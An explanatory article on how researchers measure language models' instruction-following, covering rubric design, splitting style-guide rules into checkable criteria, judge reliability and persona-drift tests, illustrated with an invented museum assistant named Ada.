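# Measuring how well language models follow complex instructions: style guides, personas and weighted criteria

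## What instruction-following means and how tests of it developed

Instruction-following is a language model's ability to meet the requirements that people set for its answer. These may concern length, format, tone, wording or content, such as a reply under 200 words, a table with two columns, or an explanation fit for a ten-year-old. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the most fundamental abilities of a language model, because it determines how well the output matches what the user wanted. It is distinct from skill at the underlying task, such as arithmetic or translation, and a model can be strong in one and weak in the other.

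A model receives requirements from users' messages and from the system prompt, the standing instructions that whoever deploys the model places before those messages. A company's system prompt often contains a style guide (a set of rules on wording, format and tone) and a persona (a character or role for the model to keep, with its own knowledge, manner and limits). Xu and colleagues treat the system prompt as turn zero of a conversation, with requirements that apply to every later turn, and grade the model on its final reply.

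### Ada, a museum's assistant

An invented example helps define the terms. A museum puts an assistant on its website. The system prompt sets eight requirements: speak as Ada, a reserved guide; use British spelling; use no exclamation marks; write at most 80 words; give times on the 24-hour clock; use no bullet lists; give correct prices and hours; and name the source page of each price. A priority line puts facts first, then length, then style and persona. The museum is open from 10:00 to 17:00 on Sundays, and its Tickets page lists £12 for adults and £6 for children. A visitor asks for Sunday hours and prices "as a list".

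The first of three possible replies, the composed one, reads: "Good morning. I am Ada. On Sundays we open from 10:00 to 17:00. Admission is £12 for adults and £6 for children, as our Tickets page sets out." The second, the cheerful one, opens with "Hi there! We're open 10am to 5pm!" and lists the two correct prices in bullets, with no source. The third, the wrong-price reply, is identical to the composed one except that it gives the adult price as £10.

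| Requirement | Composed reply | Cheerful reply | Wrong-price reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speak as Ada, a reserved guide | met | missed | met |
| British spelling | met | met | met |
| No exclamation marks | met | missed | met |
| At most 80 words | met | met | met |
| 24-hour times | met | missed | met |
| No bullet lists | met | missed | met |
| Correct prices and hours | met | met | missed |
| Source page of each price | met | missed | met |
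| Total | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Each row is a requirement, which many papers call a "constraint". To grade a reply, an evaluator turns the requirement into a criterion, a yes-or-no question such as "Is the answer 80 words or shorter?" The full list of criteria for one test item is its rubric. A checker is a program that decides whether the reply met a requirement, for example by counting words or searching for exclamation marks. A simple program can't decide whether Ada sounds reserved, so an evaluator gives that question to a judge, a language model that reads the reply and returns a verdict.

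Evaluators commonly add up the verdicts in two ways. The requirement pass rate is the share of individual requirements that the replies met, here 18 of 24, or 75%. The task pass rate is the share of test items on which the reply met every requirement. Only the composed reply did that, so the rate is one in three. Neither figure reflects the museum's priorities. The wrong-price reply met far more requirements than the cheerful one, but the museum put facts first and would presumably prefer a breezy assistant to one that misquotes the admission charge. To reflect such priorities in the score, an evaluator can give each criterion a weight, a number for how much it counts.

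The visitor asks for a list, but the system prompt forbids bullets. The priority line doesn't resolve the conflict, because it ranks only the museum's own requirements and doesn't cover visitors' requests. Someone has to decide which instruction takes precedence before grading starts. The table assumes that the museum's ban does.

### Correct, compliant and helpful

The cheerful reply is correct but breaks the house rules, while the wrong-price reply follows them but gives the wrong price. Real models make both kinds of mistake, and researchers have found ways to distinguish them.

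In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) asked Qwen3.5 models each multiple-choice question twice, once for the correct option and once for an incorrect one. They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly under the normal instruction, then counted how often it still chose the correct option when asked for an incorrect one. This filter matters because a model that cannot solve a question will often pick a wrong option anyway and so appear to follow the instruction. On a reading test for middle-school pupils, the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) chose the correct option against the instruction 95.72% of the time, and the largest (27 billion) did so 4.15% of the time.

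The same pattern appeared when the instruction was to reverse the sentiment of a text or to double the answer to a sum, except that on one arithmetic set the 27-billion-parameter model ignored the instruction more often than the 9-billion one. The failure rates may be higher than in ordinary use, because multiple-choice answers were read directly from the model's scores for the four option letters, which left no room for reasoning beforehand. Even so, a conventional accuracy test would have marked all the answers that ignored the instruction as correct.

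A model can just as easily comply with instructions without showing any competence. IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) presented in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, is a widely used test whose requirements a program can check. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) complain in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* that nonsense can pass it by avoiding commas and the letter "c". Zhou and Shbita (2026) tried something similar in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, where a dummy that replied "AAA" to every prompt scored 17.55, against 19.72 for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Both scores are poor by current standards, so the result does little to discredit a score of 90, but it does mean that a model can get part of any IFEval score without answering the prompts.

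Ada's rubric has the same flaw. Take the reply "Good morning. I am Ada." It contains no exclamation marks, no bullets, no American spellings, no false prices and no price without a source. It meets a literal reading of all eight requirements but gives the visitor no useful information. The requirement for correct prices and hours must therefore mean that the reply correctly gives the prices and hours the visitor asked for. Rubric writers often guard against this problem by including a criterion for the basic task. For an instruction in *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) to write a questionnaire for hotel guests, the first criterion is whether the text is a questionnaire.

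The ability to solve a task and the ability to follow instructions are distinct, but they affect each other. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected problems that a model had already solved and described five features of its successful answer (method, length, style, a keyword and structure). They then added those descriptions to the problem as requirements and ran it again. The model had already met all five unprompted, so the new prompt should not have been hard. Yet even the most consistent of the 21 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept only 91.4% of its successes across mathematics, question answering and code. GPT-4.1 mini met 90.9% of the requirements on IFEval and solved 77.1% of the coding problems, but it kept only 50.8% of its coding successes when the extra requirements were added.

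Some of that loss comes from rewording alone. When Qi and colleagues reworded mathematics problems at greater length without adding requirements, six smaller models lost between 2 and 7 points, compared with between 9 and 14 with the requirements. The rest of the loss is large enough that good scores on separate tests of the task and of instruction-following are weak evidence that a model will do both at once.

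Test designers disagree about whether instruction-following includes factual correctness. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids prompts that overlap with other abilities such as factuality, so that a failure would point to instruction-following alone. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) includes factuality as one of its types of constraint. A museum that requires correct prices as well as British spelling would want the second approach, but testers would then have to look more closely at a low score to tell which ability failed.

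Helpfulness is broader than either. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wanted a helpful model to follow instructions and also to infer what the user meant but left unstated. They acknowledged that their paid graders, who had not written the prompts, could misjudge what the user meant. The graders gave each output an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and separately marked yes or no for whether it satisfied the stated constraint, attempted the right task or made things up. Qin and colleagues found "helpful" a poor criterion for a similar reason, as people struggle to agree on what it covers. Wen and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for whether a text completes the basic task regardless of the other constraints.

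### How the tests developed

The first work aimed to get models to respond to instructions at all. Large models such as GPT-3 did much better with a few worked examples in the prompt than with only a description of the task. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* with instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. They rewrote 62 existing datasets in this form and held back whole types of task for testing. Their model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had worked examples. The tests measured success at the task, so a good summary would not have lost marks for exceeding a word limit.

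Academic datasets also did not resemble real use very closely. Ouyang and colleagues, who built InstructGPT at OpenAI, found that open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of what customers did with the company's models, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. They trained GPT-3 on answers that contractors had written and ranked, and evaluated the results mainly by human preference. The contractors preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. However, each preference was a single judgment of the whole answer, and pairs of contractors agreed only about 73% of the time.

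Two tests from late 2023 checked each stated requirement instead of giving a response a single verdict. Zhou and colleagues considered human grading slow, costly and hard to reproduce, and grading by another model only as good as that model, so their test, IFEval, included only requirements that a program can verify. GPT-4 met 83.57% of the individual requirements, and met every requirement on 76.89% of the prompts. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected that existing tests rated the general quality of a response and did not account for how many requirements the instruction contained. For *FollowBench*, they started from a simple instruction and added one requirement at a time, up to five, to find the point at which a model began to fail. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 satisfied about three in a row on average.

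In 2024, researchers focused on grading instructions that no program can check. Qin and colleagues objected that an overall score doesn't show why an answer received it, and that graders disagree most about answers that are partly right. They split 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions, and their expert graders agreed with one another more often on these than on a five-point scale, particularly for the harder instructions. Wen and colleagues then pointed out that a flat list of questions ignores how requirements depend on each other. Instructions in their test, ComplexBench, may ask for steps in sequence or for different things depending on a condition, and the scoring takes these dependencies into account. They had examined 600 real instructions from a chat service and found conditional and nested ones mainly among the professional instructions.

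All of these tests consisted mostly or entirely of single messages. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) dates the move to conversations to 2024, when Multi-IF spread IFEval's requirements over three turns, adding one at each later turn and keeping the old ones in force. o1-preview's score fell from 0.877 at the first turn to 0.707 at the third. He et al. found two further gaps. Most tests relied on a language model to write the prompts or the rubrics, and none of the eight earlier tests they compared covered system prompts. For their own test, AdvancedIF, human experts wrote both the prompts and the rubrics. GPT-5, the best model on average, passed 86.9% of its single-message tasks outright but only 72.8% of those with a system prompt, which is Ada's situation.

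Researchers built the tests of 2026 mainly because models scored so high on earlier ones. Xu and colleagues note that leading models now come close to perfect marks on IFEval, so it can no longer separate them. Mehta and colleagues raised the number of expert-written criteria to between 10 and 40 per prompt, and the best model in their table, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 40.4% of the tasks. Xu and colleagues spread their requirements over conversations of up to ten turns and checked one part of the test with programs and the other with judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro also led the program-checked part, passing 48.4% of tasks. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in both studies, so the exact percentages will date. The gap between meeting single criteria and meeting all of a task's criteria is more instructive. In the judged part of Xu and colleagues' test, where a task has 6.8 criteria on average,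 the 14 models met 90.6% of the single criteria, but individual models met all the criteria on between 53.0% and 76.5% of tasks.

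## Turning a style guide into criteria that can be checked

Companies write style guides for human readers, who fill in gaps and can usually tell when a rule applies. A checker or a judge needs a question with a definite answer, so the evaluator has to fill those gaps and decide when each rule applies before grading starts. This means listing the rules, labelling each by the kind of grading it needs, noting conditions and exceptions, splitting compound rules, restating what each rule's author wanted, and then writing and testing the criteria.

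### Listing the rules

In *Automated Information Extraction and Template Filling from Client Style Guides*, Graça, Cabarrão and Moniz (2026) tried to automate the first step at the translation company TransPerfect. They fed a client's style guide to GPT-4o in chunks and had it rewrite the rules as clear prompts sorted by category. GPT-4o then placed the prompts in a template that served as the system prompt for a translation model. The client had guides for seven languages, most of them about ten pages long.

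On average, the researchers had to add 12 rules that GPT-4o had missed and delete four that were too general or unnecessary. They found no invented rules, although the output sometimes departed from the client's meaning where the guide was unclear. GPT-4o handled generic punctuation and formatting conventions well but tended to miss requirements specific to the client, especially those that contradicted the general rule. A reviewer who reads only the extracted list won't notice these gaps, because everything on it looks right. It is safer to check each rule in the original guide against the list, paying most attention to the client's exceptions.

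A list that contains only exceptions also causes problems. The translation model applied the exceptions but neglected the normal rules of the target language unless the template also told it to follow them.

The researchers then had two models translate descriptions of 28 products per language using the corrected guides, and one annotator per language chose which model had followed the guide better. The annotators rated both models good in 30.6% of cases and both bad in 18.4%. In Spanish, both failed on 13 of the 28 products. These figures don't show which rules the models broke, so the researchers had to rely on recurring complaints about translated trademarks, original units left beside the converted ones, and thousands separators in the wrong style. Each complaint could have been a separate criterion, with violations counted. Separate criteria might also have made the languages easier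 to compare, since with one annotator per language, a difference between the Spanish and Danish results may be due to the annotators.

### Labels and conditions

Mehta and colleagues label every criterion in ComplexConstraints, their test of professional instructions, as objective or subjective and as explicit or implicit. Careful graders should agree on an objective criterion, such as whether Ada used an exclamation mark, but may reasonably differ on a subjective one, such as whether she sounds reserved. The label helps decide who should grade a criterion, though a simple program can't check some objective criteria, such as whether a long letter contradicts itself.

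Implicit requirements are those that a competent professional would understand without being told. Surge AI, the data company where Mehta and colleagues work, gives the example of a restaurant manager who asks for a staff schedule. The manager shouldn't have to add that employees whose religion forbids pork should not be assigned to prepare it. However, a rubric author may present a personal preference as common knowledge. If the implicit criteria are labeled, the evaluator can at least report them separately.

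Conditions and exceptions need the same care. In another of Surge AI's examples, a customer gets an automatic refund if their balance is below a threshold, unless their fraud score is too high. Two of Ada's rules have simpler conditions. The 24-hour clock rule applies only if a reply gives a time, and the source page rule only if it gives a price. If the evaluator marks a rule "not applicable" when its condition isn't met, an uninformative reply such as "Good morning. I am Ada." earns no credit for it.

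*GuideBench* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts every rule in this form, with a condition that triggers it and an operation to carry out. Language models drafted the rules, GPT-4o removed duplicates and people reviewed the remaining 537. The researchers combined these into guidelines for 1,272 tasks, such as deciding whether two products match or working out the best use of shop coupons. Of the 18 models they tested, DeepSeek-R1 did best, answering 87.26% correctly, and GPT-4o got 86.48%.

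However, GPT-4o still scored 80.90% without the guidelines. It could answer most of the tasks from general knowledge, so its high score is weak evidence that it follows rules. Removing the guidelines lowered its accuracy from 84.84% to 74.66% on matching products and from 82.76% to 68.97% on summaries, but made little difference on detecting hallucinations. An evaluator can run the same check on any style guide by giving the model the test questions without the guide. Any rule the model still follows without it needs harder questions. For instance, all three of Ada's replies meet the British spelling rule, but none contains a word that Americans spell differently. A question about the museum's colour photographs would test the rule.

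GuideBench also shows that some failures come from the way a rule is written. DeepSeek-R1 solved 65.38% of the coupon problems with the original rules, 86.54% when the researchers rewrote the rules by hand as equivalent mathematical expressions, and 30.27% when GPT-4o turned them into Python programs. Shuffling the rules made no difference. The main results don't penalize models for breaking the explicit instruction on answer format. Most models scored below 30% before GPT-4 put their answers into the required format.

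### How far to split a rule

When a criterion combines several requirements, a failing mark doesn't show which of them the model missed. He et al. give a sample rubric for a request to recommend hikes in the Ozarks, in which one criterion requires each trail name to appear in a header that is bold, italic and underlined. The headers in the sample reply were bold but not italic or underlined, so the expert marked the criterion as failed. Three separate criteria would have recorded one success and two failures, which would help someone trying to fix the model.

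Criteria can be split too far, however. Mehta and colleagues aim for the "smallest meaningful unit" rather than following the usual advice that each criterion should test one thing, because literal splitting can give credit to confidently wrong answers that resemble right ones.

Ada's wrong-price reply meets 7 of 8 requirements, or 88%. Suppose the evaluator replaces the requirement for correct prices and hours with eight criteria, which check whether the reply gives an opening time, whether that time is right, and the same two things for the closing time, the adult price and the child price. The reply fails only one of the eight, so its total rises to 14 of 15, or 93%, although the visitor still gets the wrong price. A criterion such as "Gives the adult price as £12" is large enough to be meaningful, but "Gives an adult price" is too small, because a price is no use unless it is right.

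The reply with the wrong price fails the task under either rubric, so over-splitting mainly distorts the requirement pass rate. It can still affect the task pass rate if the judge makes mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that a reply has met, and its errors are independent, a perfect reply will pass a rubric of 8 criteria 85% of the time and a rubric of 15 criteria 74% of the time.

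Mehta and colleagues give no formula for what counts as meaningful, but a sensible test is whether the user would gain anything from that part of the answer if the rest were missing. They got good results from training models on their rubrics, but they leave open which of their rubric-writing rules account for those results. Their case against literal splitting therefore rests more on reasoning than on a measured effect.

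### Restating the intent

Even a well-split rule can test the wrong thing. In an example from Mehta and colleagues, a user reading an economics article in Spanish summarises it fluently and asks for help improving their Spanish. A rubric based only on the request would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary. Mehta and colleagues therefore have their rubric writers read several replies to the prompt, restate in their own words what the user wants and why, and write the criteria from that restatement.

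*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded models on published rules without this step. The researchers took 118 statements from documents in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set out how their models should behave, and GPT-4.1 wrote 20 test prompts for each statement, 2,360 in all. A judge received the statement, with examples of good and bad behaviour, and decided whether a reply complied. When each company's own model was the judge, Anthropic's model complied with its company's rules 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. The researchers chose prompts that would draw out a mix of good and bad behaviour, so these figures don't show how often the models comply in ordinary use. Google's figure is hard to compare with the others because its rules came from a 2022 paper on an earlier chatbot, Sparrow.

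Two of OpenAI's statements had very different results. One requires refusals to be brief, usually a single sentence, and never preachy. The researchers found it straightforward to grade, and the judges passed GPT-4.1's short refusals and failed longer ones from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other requires the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm while disclaiming expertise and giving only generic advice. Nearly all the models scored badly on it. When the researchers read the judges' explanations, they found that the judges had failed replies for explaining how to perform CPR, which broke the rule's wording but served its purpose, because CPR would have prevented the harm in that situation.

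The judge had to give a single verdict on a statement that contains several demands. If the researchers had split the statement, they would probably have noticed that preventing harm can conflict with giving only generic advice.

Loosely worded criteria can have the opposite effect, so that nearly every response passes. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 writing rules of the kind found in corporate style guides. Their test, MOSAIC, has 4,000 prompts, each asking for a marketing email, product review, FAQ entry or internal memo that follows 1 to 20 of the rules. Programs checked the 13 rules on formatting, vocabulary and sentences, and GPT-4o mini judged the other 8, which covered meaning and business or legal matters.

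| Rule in MOSAIC | Graded by | Lowest and highest compliance among seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Have a clear purpose | judge | 99.0% to 100% |
| Use unambiguous language | judge | 99.1% to 100% |
| Use the given tone | judge | 99.2% to 99.95% |
| Substantiate every claim | judge | 77.7% to 93.3% |
| Avoid superlatives without a cited source | judge | 66.0% to 78.6% |
| Keep paragraphs short | program | 62.1% to 90.6% |
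| Reach a set readability score | program | 41.7% to 80.5% |
| Organise the body into lists with dashes | program | 7.0% to 98.6% |

The judge had little guidance on what counts as a clear purpose, whereas a superlative without a source is easy to spot. The two judged rules that told it what to look for are also the ones that models broke most often. Models may really be better at having a clear purpose than at using dashes, but the marking was also lenient, because the judge scored each reply from 1 to 10 and the researchers counted anything from halfway up as compliance. When two human experts graded a sample of 250 replies, their agreement with the judge was 0.82 and 0.83, compared with 0.94 with each other. A near-perfect score on a vaguely worded rule is therefore a reason to check the wording before praising the model.

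### Testing a criterion

Mehta and colleagues test every criterion before they use it. The criterion's writer drafts it, grades a reference reply by hand and checks that the judge gives the same verdict. If the verdicts differ, the writer checks whether the wording is ambiguous and revises it. The writer then edits the reply so that the correct verdict flips, for example from pass to fail, and checks that the judge's verdict flips too.

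The second half of the test matters because a judge that passes everything will agree with the author about any good reply. The edit should also be small. Ada's wrong-price reply is a good test of the criterion for correct prices because it differs from the composed reply only in the adult price, so nothing else could explain a change of verdict. The cheerful reply would be a poor test of most of her rules because it breaks five at once.

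In one case, a poem had to "avoid alliteration", and the judge flagged the phrase "his heart", whose words both begin with "h". The author had meant something narrower, so the revised criterion specified poetic alliteration, the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds. "His" is normally unstressed, so the phrase no longer counts. After the revision, the judge's verdicts matched the author's on both the original and the edited poem.

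The same check would probably have exposed the problem with OpenAI's rule on imminent harm. If an author had written a sound reply to an emergency, marked it as a pass and then seen the judge fail it, they would have had to rewrite the rule. The flip test finds wording that misleads a particular judge, but two verdicts on one reply are too small a sample to show how often that judge will be wrong on new replies. A different judge may also need different wording.

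### "Concise" and "reserved"

Suppose Ada's museum had begun with a guide that told her to be "concise". If the museum only wants short answers, the 80-word limit in Ada's prompt is enough, and a program can check it. But a reply could give the opening hours twice and still be under 80 words. To detect such padding, an evaluator could ask a judge, "Does every sentence either tell the visitor something new that they asked for or meet another rule?" The last part allows Ada's introduction and the source of the prices. To test the criterion, the author would add a sentence repeating the hours to the composed reply and check that the verdict changes. The rubric below keeps to the word limit because the museum would have to tell Ada about the extra rule before anyone marked her down for breaking it.

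"Reserved" takes more interpretation. Presumably the museum wants a voice that is polite and restrained but not cold. The criterion therefore lists violations, such as jokes, gushing and chatty greetings, and allows a plain greeting. It excludes punctuation because exclamation marks have their own criterion, and Ada shouldn't lose marks twice for the same one. For the flip test, the author could change "Good morning" in the composed reply to "Hi there, lovely to hear from you". The judge should then fail the reply on this criterion, and the other verdicts should stay the same.

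| Requirement | Applies when | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Speak as Ada, a reserved guide | always | Is the reply polite and restrained, with no jokes, gushing or chatty greetings? (A plain greeting is fine. Ignore punctuation.) |
| British spelling | a word has separate British and American spellings | Is each such word in its British form? |
| No exclamation marks | always | Is the reply free of exclamation marks? |
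| At most 80 words | always | Is the reply 80 words or shorter? |
| 24-hour times | the reply gives a time | Is every time on the 24-hour clock? |
| No bullet lists | always | Is the reply free of bullet lists? |
| Correct prices and hours | the visitor asks for them | Does the reply give the Sunday hours as 10:00 to 17:00 (in any format), the adult price as £12 and the child price as £6? |
| Source page of each price | the reply gives a price | Does the reply name the Tickets page as the source of each price? |

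The criterion for prices and hours includes the answers, as Mehta and colleagues recommend, so the judge can check the reply against those answers instead of relying on its memory. But the criterion goes out of date when the museum changes its prices.

Diao and colleagues built such changes into GuideBench. They had language models alter some of the rules so that the right answer changed too. For example, two products that counted as identical under one version of a guideline could count as different under the next. Their main results give accuracy by type of task but don't separate old rules from updated ones, so they don't show how much the changes affected accuracy. HANDBOOK.md, a newer test of long corporate policies, suggests that following rules at that scale is still difficult. It appears on the leaderboards that accompany Surge AI's *DAYJOB* and gives AI agents internal tools and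 tasks in five business areas. The top score is 52.3%, by Claude Opus 5.5.

### Two tests with expert-written rubrics

AdvancedIF and ComplexConstraints both apply most of this procedure on a large scale. AdvancedIF, by He and colleagues, has 1,645 conversations. Of these, 402 consist of a single message (with an average of 7.4 criteria), 736 test whether a model still obeys requirements from earlier turns (6.1), and 507 test whether it obeys a system prompt (9.8). The criteria cover only the final reply. The expert who wrote each prompt also wrote its criteria, which reduces the risk of a grader misreading what the expert wanted. Other people then reviewed the criteria.

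The experts kept only the prompts on which a model's final reply failed, so the scores understate how well models handle everyday requests. In the original results, GPT-5 met every criterion on an average of 77.9% of tasks across the three groups, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 74.7%. By June 2026, Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 had reached 85.0%, according to the benchmark tracker LLM Stats.

Surge AI, which supplied the experts for AdvancedIF, concluded that leading models had largely mastered that benchmark's simple, independent requirements. ComplexConstraints has fewer prompts (75) but 1,559 criteria, with a median of 19 per prompt across the benchmark and its companion training set. Many of its requirements depend on each other. In one task, four members of a film crew have tested positive for COVID, and the model has to write a memo to the crew, list the four members' close contacts, revise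 the shooting schedule and write to the bond company. It must do this without naming the sick people in the memo or breaking union rules on rest between shifts. The rubric has 33 criteria. For each prompt in ComplexConstraints, one expert drafted the task and a reference reply, an author wrote the rubric against that reply, and a second expert reviewed the result. A senior reviewer settled disagreements.

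In June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the most tasks, at 40.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 38.7%. Each prompt is worth 1.3 percentage points, so the gap between them is little more than one prompt. The larger differences are more informative. Five of the 18 models passed fewer than 5% of tasks, including GPT-5.5's immediate predecessor, GPT-5.4, at 4.9%.

### Expert-written or model-generated rubrics

This expert work is expensive, and a language model can draft a rubric in seconds. The main argument for using experts is that models miss what the user meant. Mehta and colleagues cite a 2026 study, *RubricBench*, which found that the same judge was roughly 27 points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with model-generated ones. Adding more generated rubrics helped less and less. Surge AI supplied the experts for both AdvancedIF and ComplexConstraints, so it has a commercial interest in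 showing that experts are needed, but the 27-point figure comes from other researchers.

He et al. measured how much of an expert's rubric a model can reproduce. They calculated precision, the share of generated criteria that the expert had also written, and recall, the share of the expert's criteria that the model had found. They combined the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.639 before training on thousands of expert rubrics and 0.790 afterwards. If precision and recall were equal, the trained model would still have missed about a fifth of the expert's criteria. The measure is a little harsh, because it counts a sensible criterion that the expert overlooked as an error. The model's scores would also be easier to interpret if a second expert had written rubrics for the same prompts and been scored the same way.

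Experts cost more when they have to write new criteria for each prompt. He and colleagues considered human labelling impractical for their large set of training prompts, so they used generated rubrics for training and expert-written ones for the test. In ComplexConstraints, each prompt needs a new rubric. A style guide is cheaper to cover because most of its rules apply to every answer. Purpura and colleagues used the same 21 rules across 4,000 prompts. Seven of Ada's eight criteria would work for almost any question about the museum with little or no change, and only the one containing the prices and hours would need rewriting each time. An expert could write and test the reusable criteria once, and the cost per graded reply would be small.

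For a long guide, the most efficient approach is probably to have a model draft the list and a person complete it. The translation study supports this, since GPT-4o's list was mostly accurate and the researchers described their corrections as minor. But the person has to know the client well enough to spot what is missing. Twelve missing rules per guide is a lot if they are the ones that distinguish this client from every other, because a model that had never seen the guide would score well on a test that left them out.

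## Specifying a persona and testing whether a model keeps it

The criterion for "reserved" covers only Ada's manner in a single reply. A persona also includes who the character is, what she knows and what she won't do, and a visitor may ask her twenty questions in a row. The evaluator has to break the persona into parts a judge can check, then test whether the model still shows them late in a conversation. Researchers use the term persona drift for the gradual loss of an assigned persona over a conversation, although *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a model losing track of the user's preferences.

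### The parts of a persona

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had models play well-known fictional characters and rated the performances on knowledge, style and in-character consistency. Knowledge is whether a reply fits the character's background, and style is whether it fits the character's personality and values. In-character consistency is whether the model avoids remarks that break the role, such as calling itself a language model.

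PersonaGym, a test that Samuel and colleagues published in 2025, also tests behaviour. *MOA* (2025) describes its five tasks, in which the model chooses an action in a scenario, explains an action, talks in a way that suits the persona, answers direct questions about the persona's attributes, and responds to provocative prompts on topics sensitive for that persona. Toxic replies score lower in the last task.

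One reasonable way to divide a working assistant's persona is into identity, knowledge, manner of speech, staying in character and limits. Most of these need their own test question because, for example, a visitor's question about Sunday prices doesn't test how Ada would handle a request for tax advice.

| Part | Visitor's message | Criterion for Ada |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "Who am I speaking to?" | Does the reply give the name Ada and say that she is the museum's guide? |
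| Knowledge | "What should I see first?" | Do the museum's own pages support everything the reply states about the museum? |
| Manner of speech | any | The rubric's existing criterion for "reserved" |
| Staying in character | any, after a run of other questions | Does the reply avoid mentioning its instructions or speaking as a general-purpose assistant? (Admitting to being a program when a visitor asks is fine.) |
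| Limits | "Can you check my tax return?" | Does the reply decline and offer help with the visit instead? |

Ada's prompt gives her name, job and manner, so the criteria for identity and manner come directly from it. The other three criteria are implicit, so the museum should confirm them first.

The exception for admitting to being a program shows why. Luz de Araujo and colleagues told their models never to reveal that they were AI, even if a user asked directly. That makes sense for a vampire in a role-playing game, but a museum would presumably not want its website to tell visitors that Ada is human.

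As with a style guide, the evaluator should also ask the model the same questions without the persona, in case the model is polite and restrained by default.

### What each measure misses

A 5-point rating is the most direct measure. On Luz de Araujo and colleagues' scale for style, 1 means completely out of line with the character's personality, 3 means some alignment with notable inconsistencies, and 5 means a strong match in all respects. Ratings record partial lapses, which a yes-or-no question can't distinguish from complete ones. But like any overall score, a rating doesn't identify what went wrong. If Ada gets a 3, the museum can't tell whether she told a joke or greeted the visitor too warmly.

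Averaging adds to the problem because it can hide which skills improved. PersonaGym averages the ratings of two judges, then averages its five tasks into one PersonaScore. *PsyAgent* (2026) describes a method for improving personas that raised this score for every model tested. The gains came from choosing actions, explaining them and answering questions about the persona. The speech rating hardly changed, rising for some models and falling for others. A museum that cared mainly about Ada's voice could have mistaken the higher average for an improvement in it.

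*Beyond Recall* (2026) reports published PersonaScores for ten models across 200 personas, ranging from 3.64 for Claude 3 Haiku to 4.51 for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.1 tied with the much weaker Llama 3 8B, so either maintaining a persona for one reply takes little general ability, or the scale is too coarse to separate the two models. *Beyond Recall* objects that a model can maintain a voice without anticipating what the person would decide in a new situation. That objection is a little harsh, since two of the five tasks concern actions. However, the judges score how well an action fits the persona description, and have no real person's choice to compare it with.

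*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) points out that PersonaGym scores a single reply to a single question, so it also can't detect drift. *PersonaArena* (2026) puts personas into simulated scenes instead. Three judges score the results, and another model intervenes when their scores differ too much.

Personality questionnaires measure the character more indirectly. Luz de Araujo and colleagues asked each character 44 open-ended questions, and a judge rated the answers on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The score is the average gap between these ratings and reference values for the character. Five ratings leave out much of a character, since two quite different people can have the same profile, and a character can give the wrong home town without changing its profile.

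A third option is a win rate on role-specific questions. For each question about the character's life or expertise, a judge sees the model's answer and a reference answer in random order, and picks the one that is better and truer to the character. The win rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the model's answer. This covers knowledge, which questionnaires neglect, but it combines knowledge and voice in one verdict. It also depends on the quality of the references, since a model could stay perfectly in character and still lose to an excellent reference. And the judge has to choose a winner even when both answers are bad.

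The last measure needs neither a judge nor a reference. In Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, two models hold a conversation, and the researchers ask the one with the persona the same questions before the conversation and again at intervals. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The drift at turn t is

Drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

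where A₀ is the first answer, Aₜ is the answer at turn t, and E turns an answer into its list of numbers. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so identical answers give a drift of 0, and the value rises as the answers diverge.

This measures change rather than fidelity to the persona. If Ada is chatty from the first reply and stays chatty, her drift is close to zero. Her wrong-price reply differs from the composed one by a single number, so the distance between them would probably be tiny. The measure could also count a justified change as drift. Luo and Laban asked about the character's concerns, emotions and motivations, and someone who has just received good advice might reasonably feel less worried.

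Some personas can be checked with a short program instead of a judge. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 100 system prompts with a question and a program that scores the answer from 0 to 1. If the system prompt tells the model always to reply in French, the score is the probability that the answer is in French. This avoids bias from a judge, but few programs can tell whether an answer sounds like a reserved guide.

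Another weakness of questionnaires and repeated questions is that they ask the character about herself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that models can keep answering direct questions consistently while their behaviour in free conversation drifts. Ada might still answer "Who are you?" correctly long after she has started greeting visitors with "Hi there!" A good test therefore includes ordinary requests that don't mention the persona.

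### Eight characters over a hundred rounds

*Persistent Personas?* combines several of these measures. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested seven models: two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight characters, including the vampire Lestat, the spaceship computer HAL 9000 and the office manager Michael Scott. Each model also ran without a persona as a baseline.

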